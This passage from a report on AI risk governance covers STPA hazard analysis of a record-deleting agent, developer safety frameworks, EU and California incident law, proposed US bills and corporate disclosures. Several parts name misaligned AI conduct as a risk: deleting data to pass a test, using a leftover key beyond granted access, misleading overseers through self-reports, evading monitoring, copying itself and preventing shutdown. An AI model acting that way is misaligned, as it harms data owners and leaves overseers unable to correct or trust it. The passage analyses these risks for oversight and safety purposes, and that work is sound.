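4. **Work out how each unsafe action could come about.** Only now does the analyst look for causes, such as a mix-up, a misleading report or an unwanted goal.

The third step produces a table like this one:

| How the action could be unsafe | Agent deletes records | Engineer cuts off the agent's access |
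|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | It leaves a customer's data in place after a legal request to erase it | The agent is deleting live records and the engineer does nothing |
| Harmful when given | It deletes live records | The agent is halfway through moving records, and some are now in neither place |
| Wrong time or order | It deletes the old copy before checking the new one | The engineer acts after the backups have gone |
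| Wrong duration | It clears out test records and carries on into live ones | Access returns automatically after an hour, before anyone has found the cause |

In the fourth step, the analyst might find three reasons the agent could delete live records. The agent could confuse two folders, the database could label live records as test data, or deleting the records could be the quickest way to pass a test. In all three cases, the database should refuse to delete live records until a person has confirmed the command.

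An analyst who considers the possible goal would also ask whether the agent has any other means of deleting the records, such as a key left in a file, and whether the engineer learns about deletions only from the agent's own reports. An analyst who stopped at the folder mix-up might not ask either question. STPA therefore still has analysts consider causes, but not until the fourth step. This is useful when experts on a team disagree about whether AI has goals, because they can agree on the first three steps and then list the causes each of them proposes.

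In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapted STPA to AI systems that people might lose control of. (STAMP is the theory of accidents behind STPA.) They examined a simple loop in which a person controls a process that contains an AI system, and listed ways the loop could fail. Some of these failures are mechanical, such as human error in setting the safety rules. Others are goal-directed, such as an AI system obeying commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals.

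They tested their list on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents scan chat messages for bomb threats, and found it straightforward to use. This is weak evidence of the list's value, because they tested it themselves and there was no real system whose safety they could improve. Barrett and colleagues also cite a study by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to a coding agent that might hide weaknesses in software. He found that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss.

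Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed analysis covers only one kind of control loop, and only while the system is in operation. It leaves out groups of interacting agents, AI systems that advise or replace the human controller, and malicious people. They didn't compare STPA with other methods, and they say no method can guarantee finding every hazard. It is an open question whether theirs would work for AI far more capable than people. STPA also produces a list of dangerous actions without estimating how likely they are, which limits its use to an assessor with a budget. The assessor can use it to find that a confirmation step would block three causes at once, but still has to decide whether that step is worth more than a second model supplier.

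Leveson's general observation that controls tend to decay may matter more than the details of the method. Controls decay because organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong and people's understanding of a system falls behind changes to it. She considers it a mistake to respond to an accident by fixing only what triggered it. Regular audits, and a safety check whenever somebody changes the system, would help catch this decay, whether a typing error or an agent looking for a shortcut triggers the next accident.

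### What the developers' frameworks cover

The leading AI developers publish frameworks describing how they will manage the most severe risks. These frameworks are the best public evidence of which catastrophes the companies plan for, but they do not show everything the companies spend.

| Developer and version | Misuse | Goal-directed failure and AI research | Mechanical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
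| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation | Models that could undermine human control; automated AI research | Outside the framework |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | AI self-improvement; further "research" categories | No tracked category |

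Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a warning level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level if it understands its surroundings and can avoid basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including from using the model inside the company. If the risk is too high, Google will add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

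The corresponding threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) depends partly on how people use a model. It covers systems that are heavily relied on, have extensive access to sensitive assets, and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says a developer should make a strong argument that its systems won't do this, and suggests restricting access, reviewing code and monitoring how staff use AI. These measures would also catch many ordinary mistakes. But Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to the full recommendations alone, because a company that paused while others raced ahead might make the world less safe.

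OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three capability areas. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI also began studying whether models could hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or prevent a shutdown. These behaviors are close to goal-directed failure, but OpenAI placed them in a separate research group. The framework's main response to a misaligned model falls under another category, hacking ability. As AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reads it, the framework probably requires safeguards against misalignment when a model has a high level of hacking ability and OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.

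The Hugging Face attack changed OpenAI's priorities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. That is a large overhead for a risk that was not one of the three tracked categories. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes isolating models during research, then testing their alignment and watching them closely when staff use them. Isolation protects against mechanical failures as well as goal-directed ones.

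OpenAI has also started to publish reports of misaligned behaviour, and released six in September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The reports are voluntary, and because they are about misalignment, somebody has to diagnose the cause of an incident before it qualifies. Anthropic, for example, first diagnosed its own incidents as operational failures. Under a scheme like OpenAI's, a company that did the same might not have reported them until it changed its mind.

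All three frameworks are built mainly around *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm. METR's comparison of twelve developers' policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists them as a shared feature. These thresholds suit misuse and goal-directed failure fairly well, because a model that can't write a working cyberattack is unlikely to carry one out. But they suit mechanical failure badly, because the harm from a breakdown depends on how many people rely on the model and how quickly they can manage without it. A mediocre model that runs 10,000 companies' payments could do far more damage than a highly capable one in a laboratory. Yet under Google DeepMind's framework, a model that reaches none of these thresholds poses an acceptable risk for further development and release.

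Google says its other safety practices cover risks outside the framework, and every large technology company employs engineers to prevent outages. The lack of a category for mechanical failures is therefore weak evidence that developers spend nothing on them. But it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether any developer has planned for a catastrophic mechanical failure.

### Google DeepMind's reason for leaving out mistakes

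Shah and colleagues explain why Google DeepMind concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves out mistakes, such as an agent that runs a power grid burning out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Because mistakes involve no adversary, Shah and colleagues expect standard safety engineering to work about as well as it does for human mistakes. That engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they admit this is partly because they set a high bar for "severe".

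The comparison with human mistakes is imperfect because two copies of one model may misjudge the same situation at the same moment, while two tired operators at different power stations will usually make different mistakes on different days. Standard engineering can deal with shared flaws, but only if somebody looks for them. The power companies of 2003 missed several despite decades of experience.

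Even so, the decision matters less than it seems to, because several safeguards work against both kinds of failure. Shah and colleagues list four remedies for mistakes: making models more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking that their actions are safe before they take effect, and releasing them in stages. The last three also limit goal-directed failures. Their second line of defence against misalignment treats the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring, which would also stop many mistakes. Only the first remedy affects the two kinds very differently, because a more capable model should make fewer mistakes, such as confusing folders, but if it pursues the wrong goal, it will probably do so more effectively.

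Google DeepMind's reasoning applies only to harm on a far larger scale than even the 737 MAX crashes. A hospital or an airline that cited it as a reason to neglect mistakes would be misapplying it.

### European, Californian and proposed federal rules

The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These closely match Google DeepMind's categories. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, such as those to public health and safety, so the assessment can include a mechanical failure if the developer thinks of it.

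Barrett and colleagues quote the Code's definition of loss of control, which begins with people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A broken off-switch would fit that description, but the causes listed next are mostly goal-directed, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in goals. A developer who used those causes as a checklist could easily overlook a broken off-switch.

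The EU's AI Act, the law behind the Code, defines a *serious incident* by its outcome, so the definition covers both mechanical and goal-directed failures. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

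For now, the EU's AI rules apply much more narrowly than they eventually will. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. Those rules will cover many of the uses where a mechanical failure could hurt someone, such as medical devices and critical infrastructure.

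California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report *critical safety incidents* to a state agency. Under the law, a catastrophe involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in a way that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

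Suppose a developer issues a faulty update to a model that 40 hospitals use to calculate drug doses, and 60 patients die. In the EU, the deaths alone make this a serious incident. In California, the deaths pass the law's threshold of 50, but a wrong dose doesn't easily fit any of the kinds of conduct the law lists. The developer might still have to report it as a "loss of control" that caused death, but the law doesn't define that phrase.

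Suppose a pharmacist notices the wrong doses before anyone is hurt. Neither the EU's definition nor California's clearly covers this, although Wei and Heim would count it as a near miss. California does require a developer to report when a model deceives it to get round controls or monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe, even if no harm follows, unless this happened in a test designed to produce such behaviour. That rule is sensible, since deception may be the only warning anyone gets. But California has no matching rule for a faulty update that almost kills 60 people, which is also a warning.

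The US Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, all three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in force. They differ in how much they would require of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
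- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers of advanced models get approval before release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties.

Approval before release is likely to work best for dangers that evaluators can find in the model itself, such as an ability to attack computer networks. It would do less to prevent harm when a hospital connects an approved model to its drug pumps without a dose limit. Liability for unintended actions could cover both kinds of failure, because developers don't intend their models to mix things up or to game tests. It would also give developers a financial reason to prevent whichever kind is cheaper to prevent, so the government wouldn't have to choose between them. How well liability worked would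 depend largely on how courts divided the blame between the developer and the company using the model.

### What large companies disclose

Most organisations that use AI don't develop advanced models, so the frameworks and most of these laws don't apply to them. Saeri and colleagues studied what the world's 100 largest listed companies, and 100 chosen at random from the next 900, say publicly about AI risks. They collected 539 documents and used a language model to search them for mentions of 24 risks. People then checked the results.

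| Risk | Share of the 100 largest companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 18% |
| AI misalignment | 2% |
| Risks from interacting agents | 1% |
| None of the 24 risks | 32% |

Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest companies acknowledge no AI risk. About 4% acknowledge a lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to mechanical failure, and 0.2% acknowledge misalignment. Even among the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, only two mention misalignment, while 11 mention discrimination.

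The gap between 18% and 2% doesn't show that companies have judged mechanical failure nine times as important. Companies are used to describing unreliable software in annual reports, while misalignment is a newer term that a bank's lawyers may never have needed. Companies may also manage risks that they don't write about. The researchers collected the documents in January and February 2026, months before the Hugging Face attack, so companies may say more next year. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing because neither was listed on a stock market when the study began.

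Public statements about precautions are also hard to interpret. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one precaution but only 68 acknowledged an AI risk, so at least three reported a precaution without naming any AI risk it addressed. Saeri and colleagues found that companies rarely connected a precaution to a particular risk. A reader told that a company has "human oversight" can't tell whether an employee checks the model's arithmetic, watches for the model gaming its tests, or only signs a form.

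They recommend that all large companies report on a short common list of risks, with additions based on their industry and on whether they build AI or use it. Companies that use AI would report on interacting agents, for example. In support, they cite a study of British companies that cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, relative to European peers, after the government required them to report the figures. Disclosure may do less to reduce AI risk, because a near miss with an agent is much harder to count than a tonne of carbon dioxide. If the rule were badly designed, a company could also satisfy it by copying a paragraph about misalignment from its competitors.

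### Who neglects which kind

Developers' plans for catastrophes focus much more on goal-directed failure than on mechanical failure. California's rule on close calls has the same bias. Companies that use AI have the opposite bias. They sometimes acknowledge that AI may be unreliable, but almost never that it may pursue the wrong goal. Both biases are understandable, because developers are the first to see their models' strangest behaviour, while a bank or a retailer mostly sees wrong answers and outages.

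The companies that use AI usually decide what an agent can access. Casper and Mindermann expect an agent's developer to build in permission checks, the company using it to set them for each job, and the cloud provider to supply isolated places to run it. This division of responsibility becomes dangerous when each party assumes that the others have dealt with the rest. It broke down at PocketOS, which didn't know how much access its key gave and whose cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation.

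Narrow permissions would have prevented that loss whichever explanation of the agent's behaviour is correct. Official guidance in Singapore, the United States and China already recommends them, but Casper and Mindermann report that no enforceable regulation yet requires them for agents. They also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Companies that give agents their access need stronger incentives too. To reduce both kinds of failure, a regulator could start by requiring those companies to keep a current list of everything each agent can delete, spend or send.
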